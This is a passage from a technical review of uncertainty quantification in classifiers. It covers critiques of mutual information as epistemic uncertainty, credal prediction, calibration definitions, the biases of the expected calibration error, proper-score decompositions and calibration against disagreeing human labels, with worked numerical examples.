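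| Epistemic uncertainty stays the same if the members all shift equally | Mutual information violates it |

Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict rather than ignorance. They represent complete ignorance by an ensemble whose members are spread evenly over every probability from 0 to 1, as for a coin about which nothing is known. The total entropy is 1 bit, but the mutual information is only 0.28 bits, and the remaining 0.72 bits count as noise. Mutual information reaches its maximum of 1 bit when half the members give a probability of 0 and half give 1. That pattern reflects more knowledge than complete ignorance does, because it rules out every value in between.

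The last property fails because the same gap between two members' predicted probabilities produces more mutual information near 0 or 1. Members at 0.4 and 0.6 have 0.03 bits, while members at 0.8 and 1.0 have 0.11 bits.

Mutual information can't fall when the members spread out around the same average, because the spread leaves the predictive entropy unchanged and, since entropy is concave, can only lower the expected entropy. One of the claimed violations is therefore mistaken. Wimmer and colleagues state that mutual information can fail to rise under such a spread, and *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) repeats this. Their example starts with members at 0.45 and 0.95 and ends with an even spread from 0 to 1, which moves the average from 0.70 to 0.50. Even there, the mutual information rises from 0.24 to 0.28 bits.

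A more basic objection is to treating total uncertainty as the sum of the two parts. Before any training, total and epistemic uncertainty should both be at their maximum. If they share a scale and the total is a sum, aleatoric uncertainty must then be zero, even for a fair coin. On this view, subtracting even an ideal measure of epistemic uncertainty from the total gives at best a lower limit on the true noise. The expected entropy can also misstate the noise, because it averages the members' estimates, which can be poor when the members have little data.

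The experiments support the last concern. Wimmer and colleagues trained ensembles of ten large networks on increasing shares of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The values below are averaged over the test images and scaled so that the maximum entropy is 1.

| Share of training data | Expected entropy | Mutual information | Mutual information as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
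| 1% | 0.71 | 0.23 | 25% |
| 2% | 0.44 | 0.33 | 43% |
| 10% | 0.16 | 0.15 | 50% |
| 100% | 0.05 | 0.07 | 59% |

As the networks learned from more data, the estimate of noise fell to about a fifteenth of its initial value, even though the test photographs were as ambiguous as before. Disagreement also fell overall, as it should, but its share of the total more than doubled. The networks trained on 1% of the data were poor classifiers, and Wimmer and colleagues caution that uncertainty estimates can't be expected to make sense when a model fails at its basic task.

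The method of building the ensemble mattered too. On 1% of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, ten separately trained networks had an expected entropy of 0.03 and a mutual information of 0.02. A Laplace approximation (unrelated to the Laplace correction), which trains one network and then samples ten variants of its weights, gave 0.01 and 0.77. Its total uncertainty was therefore much higher, and nearly all of it was classed as ignorance.

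Some results were closer to what the theory predicts. When Wimmer and colleagues reduced the CIFAR-10 photographs to the lowest resolution they tested, the expected entropy of the ten networks rose from 0.05 to 0.70. The loss of detail made the images ambiguous, so the measured noise should have risen.

On the tabular data, which had two features and four classes, greater overlap between the classes raised both noise and disagreement for a random forest, but only noise for an ensemble of small networks. When three-quarters of the labels were random, the forest's noise estimate was still moderate. Wimmer and colleagues judge that the total entropy behaved fairly sensibly across the experiments, but that its split into noise and disagreement was often implausible.

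### Replies and replacements

Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, reply that uncertainty measures follow from the choice of a loss, so the properties one can demand depend on that choice too. The log loss leads to expected entropy and mutual information. With two classes, the squared loss leads to a split based on variance:

$$\bar p(1-\bar p) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p^{(m)}(1-p^{(m)}) + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} (p^{(m)}-\bar p)^2$$

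When two members predict probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the total uncertainty of 0.25 splits into 0.09 for noise and 0.16 for disagreement. Disagreement is 0.01 both for predictions of 0.4 and 0.6 and for predictions of 0.8 and 1.0, so shifting both predictions equally no longer changes it. Alamri and colleagues prove that only quadratic losses have this property.

A drawback of any quadratic loss with two classes is that it limits the penalty for expecting an impossible outcome. Under the log loss, the penalty for expecting an outcome grows without limit as its true probability approaches zero. The log loss also gives much more weight to a gap between 0.01 and 0.03 than to one between 0.50 and 0.52. This may be an advantage for rare diseases, where the first gap is a threefold difference in risk.

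*An Isotropic Approach* adopts the variance for each class, which it says avoids the faults it lists for mutual information. But variance doesn't solve the problem of complete ignorance. If the members' predictions are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the variance is 0.08, while if half the members predict 0 and half predict 1, it is 0.25.

*Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) approximates the mutual information by a sum over classes, to show which classes the members disagree about. Each class's term is the variance of its probability across the members, divided by twice the average probability. For the members at (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), each class contributes 0.23 bits, so the sum is 0.46 bits, while the exact mutual information is 0.53. A hospital could use the breakdown to treat disagreement about cancer differently from disagreement between two harmless diagnoses. The sum still violates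 the properties concerning complete ignorance and equal shifts.

None of these replacements can detect a mistake that all the members share. Ten networks that have learned the same wrong rule can have low entropy and no disagreement while being wrong every time. The decomposition by Alamri and colleagues has a third term, grounding, for the gap between the averaged prediction and the true probabilities, but calculating it requires knowing the true probabilities.

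Alamri and colleagues also decline to call mutual information "epistemic", because the formula compares the current members with one another and doesn't measure how their predictions would change with more data. They divide disagreement further, into a part due to the particular training data and a part due to randomness in the training procedure. The members of a deep ensemble normally share their training data and differ only in their random starts, so their disagreement reflects only the randomness in training. Disagreement in a forest reflects both parts, because each tree gets its own resample, which imitates drawing new data, and the random choice of features adds procedural randomness.

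### Whether the parts separate in practice

Christensen and colleagues show that a small ensemble can produce only a few values of mutual information when all its members are certain. Suppose ten members each give one of two classes a probability of 1. The expected entropy is then zero, and the mutual information depends only on the vote. It is 0 bits for a vote of 10 to 0 and 0.47 bits for a vote of 9 to 1. A value between these is possible only if at least one member is less than certain, which adds expected entropy.

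When an ensemble's predictive entropy is low, disagreement can't account for most of it. For ten members and two classes with a predictive entropy of 0.08 bits, the expected entropy must be at least 0.047 bits, which leaves at most 0.033 for mutual information. The restriction applies when the expected entropy is below 1/*M* bits, or 0.1 bits for ten members. Modern networks are so confident that many of their predictions fall in this range. Christensen and colleagues prove the exact boundary for two classes. Their simulations support it for more classes, but there it remains a conjecture.

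Small ensembles also underestimate disagreement on average, since a few members rarely cover the full range of plausible predictions. In Wimmer and colleagues' experiment with all the CIFAR-10 data, using five networks instead of ten lowered the mutual information from 0.071 to 0.059 but left the expected entropy at 0.048. Christensen and colleagues reduce this bias with a standard correction that compares the full ensemble with versions that each omit one member.

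Larger networks tend to disagree less. In Christensen and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, disagreement fell to about 20% of the total for the largest models, which had about 41 million weights. They attribute this partly to the arithmetical limit. They also cite Kirsch's (2025) proposal that a large network may itself act as an ensemble, averaging away differences that would otherwise appear between members. Size can't be the only influence, because the networks that gave Wimmer and colleagues their figure of 59% came from the same family and were even larger.

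The split is meant to separate ignorance from noise, but it often fails to do so. Mutual information should be better than expected entropy at detecting images from classes that were absent in training, but in tests by Christensen and colleagues, expected entropy was often better. *An Isotropic Approach* cites work by Tomov and colleagues (2025) in which existing estimates of epistemic uncertainty became almost random once the data contained substantial noise.

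A more modest aim is to improve the final probabilities by adjusting the two parts. *JUCAL* (2026) calibrates an ensemble with two fitted numbers, one mainly for noise and one mainly for disagreement, whereas temperature scaling uses only one. According to the paper, no calibration method can adjust one part without affecting the other at all.

Researchers disagree about what follows from these failures. According to Alamri and colleagues, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) question whether dividing uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic is meaningful at all, while Sale and colleagues (2026) defend the division and blame particular mathematical frameworks. The evidence above is more direct evidence against the entropy measures than against the distinction itself. The coin with thousands of recorded tosses still differs from the untested coin, even if mutual information measures the difference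 poorly.

### Measuring plausibility instead of disagreement

A different approach is to work out which probabilities the data leave plausible. For a decision tree, Shaker and Hüllermeier do this within each leaf. For every possible probability θ of the positive class, they calculate a relative likelihood, which is the likelihood of θ given the leaf's training cases divided by that of the best-fitting value. In a leaf with one positive case, θ = 1 fits best. The case is half as likely under θ = 0.5, so the relative likelihood of θ = 0.5 is 0.5.

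The support for the positive class is high if some plausible θ clearly favours it. For each θ, the method takes the smaller of the relative likelihood and the lead of the positive class (2θ − 1). The support is the largest of these values over all θ. The support for the negative class uses 1 − 2θ instead. Epistemic uncertainty is the smaller of the two supports, so it is high when both classes have strong support. Aleatoric uncertainty is 1 minus the larger support, so it is high when neither class has strong support. The forest averages both uncertainties over its trees.

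| Training cases in the leaf | Epistemic uncertainty | Aleatoric uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 |
| 1 positive | 0.33 | 0 |
| 1 positive, 1 negative | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| 10 positive, 10 negative | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 50 positive, 50 negative | 0.18 | 0.82 |

These values behave much more like the coins. With no data, all the uncertainty is epistemic, and as evidence for an even split accumulates, the uncertainty becomes aleatoric. The entropy of the class shares is 1 bit in each of the last three leaves, whether the leaf holds 2 cases or 100. In Shaker and Hüllermeier's experiments, however, neither approach was systematically better for choosing which predictions to set aside.

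The same idea can produce a credal set, a set of plausible predictive distributions. *Efficient Credal Prediction Through Decalibration* (Hofman, Löhr and colleagues, 2026) constructs one from a single trained network. The method adds a constant to the network's raw score for one class on every training example and increases it until the likelihood of the training labels falls to a chosen fraction of its original value. Adding that constant to the class's score for a new input gives the highest plausible probability for the class, and lowering the score in the same way gives the lowest. The set contains every distribution whose probabilities all lie within their classes' intervals.

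The procedure needs no retraining, so it works for large existing models when an ensemble would take too much computation. But the same constants apply to every input, so the interval for a class depends only on the probability the network originally gave it. Two scans with a 30% probability of cancer receive the same interval for cancer, even if one resembles thousands of training examples and the other none.

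## Measuring whether predicted probabilities match observed frequencies

Entropy, mutual information and credal sets are all derived from a classifier's own probabilities, so any error in those probabilities carries over to all three. Checking for such errors requires labelled cases that were not used in training. The basic method groups cases with similar predictions and compares how often each class occurs in a group with its predicted probability. The result depends on which predictions count as similar, so calibration has several definitions.

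### Four definitions of calibration

Let *X* be an input, *Y* its true class, *q*(*X*) its true class probabilities and *p*(*X*) the classifier's predictive distribution. *Random Forest Calibration* (Shaker and Hüllermeier, 2025) describes four versions of calibration, listed here from strictest to least strict.

| Version | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Single instance | $p(X) = q(X)$ for every input |
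| Whole distribution | $P(Y = j \mid p(X) = p) = p_j$ for every class *j* and every distribution *p* that the classifier gives |
| Class by class | $P(Y = j \mid p_j(X) = s) = s$ for every class *j* and every probability *s* |
| Top label | $P(Y = \text{predicted label} \mid \text{confidence} = s) = s$ for every *s* |

People most often measure top-label calibration, which ignores every class except the predicted one. Suppose a classifier gives a large group of scans probabilities of 0.6 for a harmless cyst, 0.3 for a harmless nodule and 0.1 for cancer. If the true frequencies are 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, its confidence in the predicted class is exactly right, yet cancer is three times as common as predicted. Class-by-class calibration would rule out this mismatch.

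Even class-by-class calibration can hide errors. The table shows three equally large groups of inputs.

| Predicted probabilities | True frequencies |
|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.3, 0.1, 0.6 |
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.1, 0.4, 0.5 |
| 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 |

The classifier gives the first class a probability of 0.2 in two of the groups, where the true frequencies of that class are 0.3 and 0.1. These average 0.2, so the predicted probability matches the average frequency. The same happens for the other two classes, although all three predicted distributions are wrong. This can't happen with only two classes, because the probability of one determines the probability of the other.

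Calibration of the whole predicted distribution is hard to measure because few inputs share the same list of probabilities. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification* (2025) attributes this difficulty to conditioning on a whole vector instead of one number. With three classes and probabilities in steps of 0.1, there are 66 possible distributions. With ten classes there are 92,378, so most would match no image in a test set of 10,000.

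Researchers can test single-instance calibration only on simulated data, where they set the true probabilities themselves. In ordinary data, each patient appears once, and a single outcome can't show whether the predicted probability was right. Pooling similar patients would give a frequency, but using it to check one patient's prediction assumes that they all have the same true risk.

### Reliability diagrams and the expected calibration error

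A reliability diagram shows top-label calibration. It groups test predictions into confidence bins, such as 0.5 to 0.6 and 0.6 to 0.7, and plots the share of correct predictions in each bin against the bin's average confidence. A calibrated classifier's points lie near the diagonal, and an overconfident classifier's points lie below it. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, advises placing each point at the bin's average confidence instead of its centre, because predictions may be bunched at one end of the bin.

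The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. It is the average vertical distance from the diagonal, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\left|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\right|$$

Suppose a classifier makes 100 predictions with confidence 0.9, of which 80 are correct, and 100 with confidence 0.6, of which 60 are correct. The gaps are 0.1 and 0, and each bin holds half of the predictions:

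$$\text{ECE} = \tfrac{100}{200} \times |0.8 - 0.9| + \tfrac{100}{200} \times |0.6 - 0.6| = 0.05$$

The ECE doesn't show whether a classifier is overconfident or underconfident. Leaving out the absolute value signs gives a signed version, which is −0.05 here because average accuracy is below average confidence. However, errors in opposite directions cancel in the signed version. If 70 of the predictions at 0.6 had been correct, the ECE would be 0.10, but the signed version would be 0 because the underconfidence at 0.6 would offset the overconfidence at 0.9.

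Some studies calculate the ECE for each class separately and average the results. With many classes, this average is usually smaller than the top-label ECE, because most classes receive probabilities near zero, which leaves little room for error. The two measures therefore shouldn't be compared with each other. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Tao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports a top-label ECE of 5.0% and a class-by-class ECE of 1.1% for the same network, which sorts photographs into ten classes.

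### What is wrong with the ECE

*Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) identifies two sources of error in any binned estimate, sampling noise and opposite errors that cancel within a bin. Sampling noise pushes the ECE up, while cancellation pushes it down.

The ECE is too low when overconfident and underconfident predictions in the same bin cancel out. In the example with 80 of 100 predictions correct at confidence 0.9 and 70 of 100 correct at 0.6, putting all 200 predictions in one bin would give an average confidence of 0.75 and an accuracy of 75%, so the ECE would fall from 0.10 to 0. Narrower bins reduce this problem, but errors can still cancel inside any bin.

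Sampling noise makes the ECE too high, because chance differences between accuracy and confidence count as error in either direction. If the classifier in the first example were perfectly calibrated, its accuracy would still differ from its confidence by an average of 0.024 on 100 predictions at 0.9, and by 0.039 on 100 predictions at 0.6. Its expected ECE would be about 0.03, so the measured 0.05 is much weaker evidence of miscalibration than it appears. Spreading the same 200 predictions over 20 bins of ten would raise the expected ECE of a perfectly calibrated classifier to nearly 0.10.

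An expected calibration error (ECE) means little unless the number of predictions and bins is also reported. The usual choice is 10 to 20 bins, but *Multiclass Calibration Assessment and Recalibration of Probability Predictions* (Vennos, Xing and Franck, 2026) uses the square root of the number of cases, which is 100 bins for a test set of 10,000. Lane cites an experiment that used cross-validation on 5,000 cases to select the number of bins and arrived at 14, so the usual range may be sensible for data sets of that size.

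Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, measured the upward bias on tasks where they knew the true calibration error. They took the predictions of 176 real two-class classifiers for tabular data and trained a separate model to estimate how often each prediction came true. They then treated those estimates as the true probabilities and drew new labels from them. The median true calibration error was only 0.012. Most methods that, like the ECE, fit their bins or curves to the same cases on which they measure the error overestimated it on 69% to 98% of the draws.

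The bias can reverse a comparison between models. Shaker and Hüllermeier cite an experiment in which a perfectly calibrated model could have a higher measured error than a mediocre one on small samples. According to simulations that Lane reviews, reliably detecting a calibration error of 10% takes at least 500 cases, and detecting one of 2% takes 10,000. This is a problem for medical studies with a few hundred patients.

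Chatterjee and Barber (2026) explain in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* that, however much data is available, no method can reliably estimate the squared calibration error without some assumption about the data. For example, a model's outputs might all lie near 0.5 and never repeat exactly. Every case might have a 50% chance of being positive, or cases with an output of 0.50001 might always be positive, those with 0.50002 always negative, and so on in no visible pattern. The data would look the same either way, but the squared error is 0 in the first situation and 0.25 in the second. Real classifiers are unlikely to behave in the second way, and assuming that true frequencies change fairly smoothly with the prediction is enough to make estimation possible.

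Even with unlimited data, a classifier that always predicts the base rate has an ECE of zero. If home teams win 60% of football matches, for example, a program that gives every home team a 60% chance gets this perfect score.

The ECE also barely reflects errors in the predicted probabilities of rare events. If a model predicts a 0.1% risk of a disease for patients whose true risk is 1%, the gap is only 0.009, even though the true risk is ten times the predicted one. The hypothetical heart attack model whose predicted risks were 20 times too low could have a small ECE if most patients were healthy.

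Finally, errors on different kinds of input can cancel out. Lane describes work by Xiong and colleagues, who found that networks tend to be overconfident on inputs with few similar examples in the data and underconfident on inputs with many. To address this, they bin predictions by both confidence and distance to the ten nearest neighbours. This reveals some of the error that cancelling hides, but leaves fewer cases in each bin, which adds noise.

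### Alternatives to the standard ECE

Lane counts 82 calibration metrics, including some for object detection, and concludes that none is best for every purpose. Many of them fix a particular weakness of the ECE.

The simplest fix is to choose bin edges so that every bin holds the same number of cases. Networks often give most of their predictions a confidence above 0.9, so equal-width bins at the lower end are nearly empty. Bins with equal counts had less bias in the simulations that Lane reviews. They also did well in Berta and colleagues' test, tying with the new method on two-class problems when the error was measured as an absolute difference.

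Debiased versions subtract the error that chance alone would produce. For the 200 predictions above, the weighted average of the squared gaps is 0.0050, and the correction Lane gives lowers it to 0.0033. A well-calibrated classifier can get a slightly negative value, which means that its gaps were smaller than chance would normally make them.

Kernel methods replace the bins with a smooth curve, giving nearby predictions more weight than distant ones at each point. Because there are no bin edges, a tiny change in one prediction can't make the result jump. The user has to choose how much smoothing to apply, except in smooth ECE, which sets it automatically.

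Cumulative methods don't require this choice. They sort the cases by predicted probability and keep a running total of outcome minus prediction, divided by the number of cases. The total stays close to zero if the classifier is calibrated, and its largest distance from zero is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov calibration error. For the 200 predictions, the total is about zero after the group at 0.6 and drops to −0.05 by the end of the group at 0.9. Lane cites one comparison in which this measure stayed consistent as the amount of data changed, while the ECE did not.

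Chatterjee and Barber's rankECE also sorts the cases, but it compares neighbours. For two classes, with $y_i$ equal to 1 if case *i* is positive and 0 otherwise, and $p_i$ its predicted probability, it is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}(y_i - p_i)(y_{i+1} - p_{i+1})$$

If the classifier is calibrated, each difference averages zero and is independent of the next, so the product of the two also averages zero. If the true frequency is 0.1 below the prediction throughout some range, both differences average −0.1 and their product averages 0.01, which is the squared error. On average, rankECE never exceeds the true squared error, and it is only slightly below it if the true frequencies change smoothly. The expected value of rankECE is zero only when the classifier is perfectly calibrated, which is not true of a binned estimate.

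Vennos and colleagues offer a statistical test instead of a score. They allow each class's log odds, measured against one reference class, to be shifted and rescaled:

$$\ln\frac{g_j}{g_K} = \ln \delta_j + \gamma_j \ln\frac{p_j}{p_K}$$

Here *p* is the original prediction, *g* the adjusted one and *K* the reference class. If the classifier is calibrated, every δ and γ should be 1. The test checks whether the best-fitting values explain the labels better than values of 1 do, by more than chance would account for. In one example, the fitted adjustment lowers a network's confidence that a blurry photograph shows a plane from 0.94 to 0.80. The method uses only probabilities, so it also works for random forests, which have no raw scores.

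This kind of test can miss faults that no shift or rescaling would reduce. It can also detect errors too small to matter. Lane notes that no real classifier is perfectly calibrated, so every classifier will fail the test given enough data. The size of the error is therefore more important than whether it differs from zero.

### Proper scores

The Brier score and the log loss need no bins because they compare each prediction with its own label. Both are strictly proper, meaning that stating any probabilities other than the true ones makes the expected score worse.

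With two classes, the expected Brier score for stating *p* when the true probability is *q* is

$$2(p-q)^2 + 2q(1-q)$$

The second term doesn't depend on *p*, and the first is smallest at *p* = *q*. (Lane divides the Brier score by the number of classes, so two-class values in that version are half as large.) Using the absolute difference between prediction and outcome as the score would reward exaggeration. The table shows a forecaster's expected scores when the true probability is 0.8.

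| Stated probability | Brier score | Log loss (bits) | Absolute difference, summed over both classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| 0.9 | 0.34 | 0.79 | 0.52 |
| 1.0 | 0.40 | Infinite | 0.40 |

The log loss is infinite in the last row because the forecaster has ruled out something that happens 20% of the time. Such a severe penalty is sometimes right, but it lets one case decide the result. A single mislabelled example makes the loss infinite if the classifier gave the recorded class a probability of zero. A forest does that whenever none of its trees has a case of that class in the leaf the example reaches.

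Proper scores also distinguish the football program from a better one, even when both have an ECE of zero. The football program's Brier score is 0.48. A program that gives half the home teams an 80% chance and the other half 40%, and is right about both groups, has a Brier score of 0.40.

A proper score doesn't measure calibration alone, so a perfectly calibrated classifier still gets a poor score if the outcomes are hard to predict. A Brier score of 0.40 could come from a calibrated model on a hard task or a badly calibrated one on an easy task.

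### Calibration loss, grouping loss and irreducible loss

The expected score can be split into parts that separate these explanations. Let *c*(*X*) be the true class frequencies among all inputs that receive the same prediction as *X*. Shaker and Hüllermeier give the decomposition, which holds for any strictly proper score:

$$\text{expected loss} = \underbrace{E[d(p, c)]}_{\text{calibration}} + \underbrace{E[d(c, q)]}_{\text{grouping}} + \underbrace{E[e(q)]}_{\text{irreducible}}$$

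The calibration loss is the distance between the predictions and the corresponding observed frequencies. The grouping loss comes from giving the same prediction to inputs whose true probabilities differ. The irreducible loss is the loss that remains even if the forecaster knows the true probabilities of every input. For the Brier score, *d* is the squared distance and *e* is the Gini index. For the log loss, *d* is the Kullback-Leibler divergence and *e* is Shannon's entropy.

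Eight equally common inputs have true probabilities 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 of being positive. A small decision tree separates the first four from the last four, and predicts 0.8 for the first group and 0.2 for the second. The true frequencies of positives in these groups are 0.75 and 0.25. These numbers reproduce Shaker and Hüllermeier's example, in the first row below.

| Predictions | Calibration loss | Grouping loss | Irreducible loss | Expected Brier score |
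|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.005 | 0.025 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| 0.75 and 0.25 | 0 | 0.025 | 0.35 | 0.375 |
| 0.5 for every input | 0 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| The true probabilities | 0 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

Always predicting the base rate removes the calibration loss but has the highest grouping loss, so its ECE is zero but its Brier score is not. Correcting 0.8 to 0.75 reduces the loss only slightly here. Most of the avoidable loss comes from giving the four inputs in each group the same probability, so adjusting the tree's two probabilities can't remove it. Reducing it requires a classifier that distinguishes more inputs. In a forest, deeper trees can lower the grouping loss but raise the calibration loss.

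The grouping loss and the irreducible loss can't be separated using ordinary data, because both depend on the true probabilities of single inputs. An older decomposition from weather forecasting uses only quantities that can be estimated. It starts with the score for always predicting the base rate (0.50 in this example), subtracts the improvement from separating the groups (0.125), and adds the calibration loss (0.005). The total is again 0.38. This is practical for forecasters because they repeat values such as "70%" or "80%" often enough. Networks rarely give exactly the same probability twice, so their predictions again need some form of grouping or smoothing.

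Berta and colleagues' V-ECE treats the calibration loss as the improvement that the best possible correction would bring. In the example, changing 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.75 and 0.25 lowers the Brier score from 0.38 to 0.375, so the calibration loss is 0.005. Their method fits a correction on part of the test data and measures the improvement on the rest. Other scores extend the idea to the absolute gap that the ECE is meant to measure.

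A poor correction brings less improvement than the best one, so V-ECE tends to be too low. With two classes, its median estimate of the absolute error was 84% of the true value. With three or more, it was 72%, and V-ECE was the most accurate of the methods tested. It seems sensible to use it alongside the ordinary ECE because the two usually err in opposite directions. The comparison relies on tabular data and on another model to represent realistic miscalibration.

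### When human labellers disagree

All these measures assume that the recorded label is correct, but in many data sets it is a majority vote. If 70 of 100 people say that a blurred animal is a cat and 30 say it is a dog, the recorded label is "cat", and a classifier that gives "cat" a probability of 1 gets a perfect score. But if the aim is to predict what a randomly chosen person would say, the right probability is 0.7.

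Tao and colleagues show how calibration to majority labels can make this worse. They built an artificial data set with two clear clusters of points and one ambiguous cluster, where labellers would split 70 to 30. They then calibrated a small network with temperature scaling. The ECE fell from 3.25% to 1.11% when measured against majority labels, but rose from 6.26% to 9.64% when measured against labels drawn at random from the labellers' split. The majority label in the ambiguous cluster was always the same, so higher confidence there would improve the fit to the majority labels.

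They also tested eight networks on four larger data sets. CIFAR-10H has about 51 human labels for each of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test photographs. ChaosNLI has 100 judgements per sentence pair on whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. ISIC 2019 and DermaMNIST contain images of skin conditions, for which Tao and colleagues simulated nine and five labellers per image. The table gives the ECE against the spread of labels. The last two columns both use temperature scaling and differ only in the labels used to fit it.

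| Data set and network | Uncalibrated (%) | Calibrated to majority labels (%) | Calibrated to the spread of labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H, ResNet-50 | 5.0 | 4.3 | 1.5 |
| CIFAR-10H, ViT-B/16 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 0.9 |
| ChaosNLI, RoBERTa-Large | 27.8 | 10.6 | 3.2 |
| ChaosNLI, DeBERTa-v3 | 36.0 | 11.6 | 3.5 |
| ISIC 2019, EfficientNet-B4 | 25.9 | 18.7 | 9.8 |
| ISIC 2019, ViT-S/16 | 21.3 | 17.0 | 7.1 |
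| DermaMNIST, ResNet-18 | 34.6 | 22.3 | 5.1 |
| DermaMNIST, ViT-S/16 | 37.6 | 24.7 | 3.3 |

Calibrating to majority labels reduced the error in all eight cases, unlike in the artificial example, but most of the error remained on three of the four data sets. A more flexible method fitted to the same labels did worse than temperature scaling in seven of the eight cases, so the labels seem to be the main problem. The medical figures are weaker evidence than the others because the simulated disagreement depends only on the diagnosis and is therefore the same for an obvious melanoma as for a doubtful one.

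Dogah (2026), in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, found the same pattern with the Brier score. In all nine tests on CIFAR-10H and ChaosNLI, calibrating to the spread of human labels gave a better score against that spread. The average advantage was 0.003 for the photographs in CIFAR-10H and 0.079 for the sentences in ChaosNLI.

Some of the difference for sentences probably comes from the data used to fit the temperatures. Dogah fitted the majority-label temperature on a separate validation set but the other temperature on half of the test examples. The second temperature also reduced the ECE against majority labels in five of the six language tests, in one case from 0.24 to 0.04. So the networks were poorly calibrated on ChaosNLI even by the usual standard, and part of the improvement came from fitting on more suitable data. Tao and colleagues avoided this problem by fitting both temperatures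 on the same examples.

Whether the spread of opinion is the right target depends on the task. When the task is to judge what a sentence means, there may be nothing else to predict. But if 30% of dermatologists call a mole malignant, its chance of being malignant isn't necessarily 30%, and biopsy results would be better labels where they exist.

Calibrating a classifier to people's opinions does not require several labels per example. Tao and colleagues got nearly the same results with one randomly chosen person's label per example as with the full set of labels, and the ECE differed by less than 0.6 percentage points in every case. This works because the log loss is proper and, if 30% of people would call a certain kind of image a dog, about 30% of those images will be labelled "dog". Taking a majority vote first would remove this information.

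## Testing whether high entropy goes with more errors

Calibration tests usually assess confidence, but many systems sort their cases by entropy, so entropy needs its own tests. These can check whether the level of entropy is right, so that a group of scans with 0.47 bits each has as many wrong labels as 0.47 bits implies. They can also check whether entropy ranks wrong predictions above correct ones. A hospital that refers the 20% of scans with the highest entropy needs only the ranking to be right. If it refers every scan above a fixed cut-off, or shows doctors how doubtful each case is, the level matters too.

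### Error rates at each level of entropy

The most direct way to test the level of entropy is to group predictions by entropy and compare each group's error rate with the rate implied by its predicted probabilities. With two classes, each entropy value corresponds to one confidence, and therefore to one implied error rate, which is given in the second column of the table. The other two columns show simpler rules that some studies use instead.

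| Entropy (bits) | Error rate implied by the probabilities | Error rate equal to entropy | Error rate equal to half the entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 1% | 8% | 4% |
| 0.29 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 0.47 | 10% | 47% | 23% |
| 0.72 | 20% | 72% | 36% |
| 0.88 | 30% | 88% | 44% |
| 1.00 | 50% | 100% | 50% |

With three or more classes, predictions with similar entropy can have different chances of error, so a group's implied error rate is the average of 1 minus the confidence across its predictions. Suppose a group contains 60 images like the chicken, with confidence 0.69 (1.17 bits), and 40 like the cat-or-dog photo, with confidence 0.50 (1.07 bits). About 39 of the 100 labels should be wrong.

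The rule in the third column comes from *Well-calibrated Model Uncertainty with Temperature Scaling for Dropout Variational Inference* (Laves, Ihler and colleagues, 2019). The paper's uncertainty calibration error (UCE) compares each group's error rate directly with its normalised entropy, so predictions with a normalised entropy of 0.2 should be wrong 20% of the time. The definition of calibration doesn't imply this. With two classes, calibrated predictions with that entropy are wrong only about 3% of the time. Under UCE, every prediction at the maximum entropy should be wrong, although a guess between two equally likely classes is right half the time.

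*A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (2025), a study of signals from optical pulse sensors, accounts for this last problem. For two classes, it treats a classifier as perfectly calibrated when its error rate is half the entropy. That error rate is correct when the entropy is 0 or 1 bit but too high in between, because half the entropy is the Hellman-Raviv upper limit on error.

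The *Good Practice Guide for quantifying uncertainties for machine learning models* (2026) also finds no clear reason why error rate and normalised entropy should be equal. It cites simulations in *Extending confidence calibration to generalised measures of variation* (2026), where predictions that were calibrated by design looked poorly calibrated under UCE. The latter paper proposes replacing UCE with a measure that compares the entropy of the predicted probabilities, ranked from most to least probable, with the entropy of the observed frequencies for the same ranks.

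UCE is less misleading when there are many classes. If the remaining probability is spread evenly, a confidence of 0.9 gives a normalised entropy of 0.47 with two classes, 0.24 with ten and 0.17 with a hundred. The last value is the closest to the 10% error rate. This may explain why, after temperature scaling, Laves and colleagues' network for ten classes had an ECE of only 0.5 percentage points but a UCE of 5.3, while the two measures differed by at most half a point for their two networks with a hundred classes.

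### Comparing mean entropy with mean log loss

Comparing average entropy with average log loss also tests the level of entropy, without dividing the predictions into groups. Entropy is the log loss to expect if the predicted probabilities are true, so the two should be equal on average for a calibrated classifier.

To prove this, take all the inputs that receive the same predictive distribution *p*. If the whole distribution is calibrated, class *k* is the true class for a share $p_k$ of them, and each of those cases has a log loss of $-\log_2 p_k$. The mean log loss of these inputs is therefore

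$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k\,(-\log_2 p_k) = H(p)$$

which is exactly their entropy. Since this holds for every distribution that the classifier gives, it also holds for the average over all inputs.

*Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) gives a two-part version of the earlier decomposition. It leads to the same result, that only the average entropy of the predictions remains when the calibration loss is zero.

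If the classifier is not calibrated, let $c_k$ be the true frequency of class *k* among inputs with the same prediction. Then

$$\text{mean log loss} - \text{mean entropy} = E\left[\sum_{k=1}^{K} (c_k - p_k)(-\log_2 p_k)\right]$$

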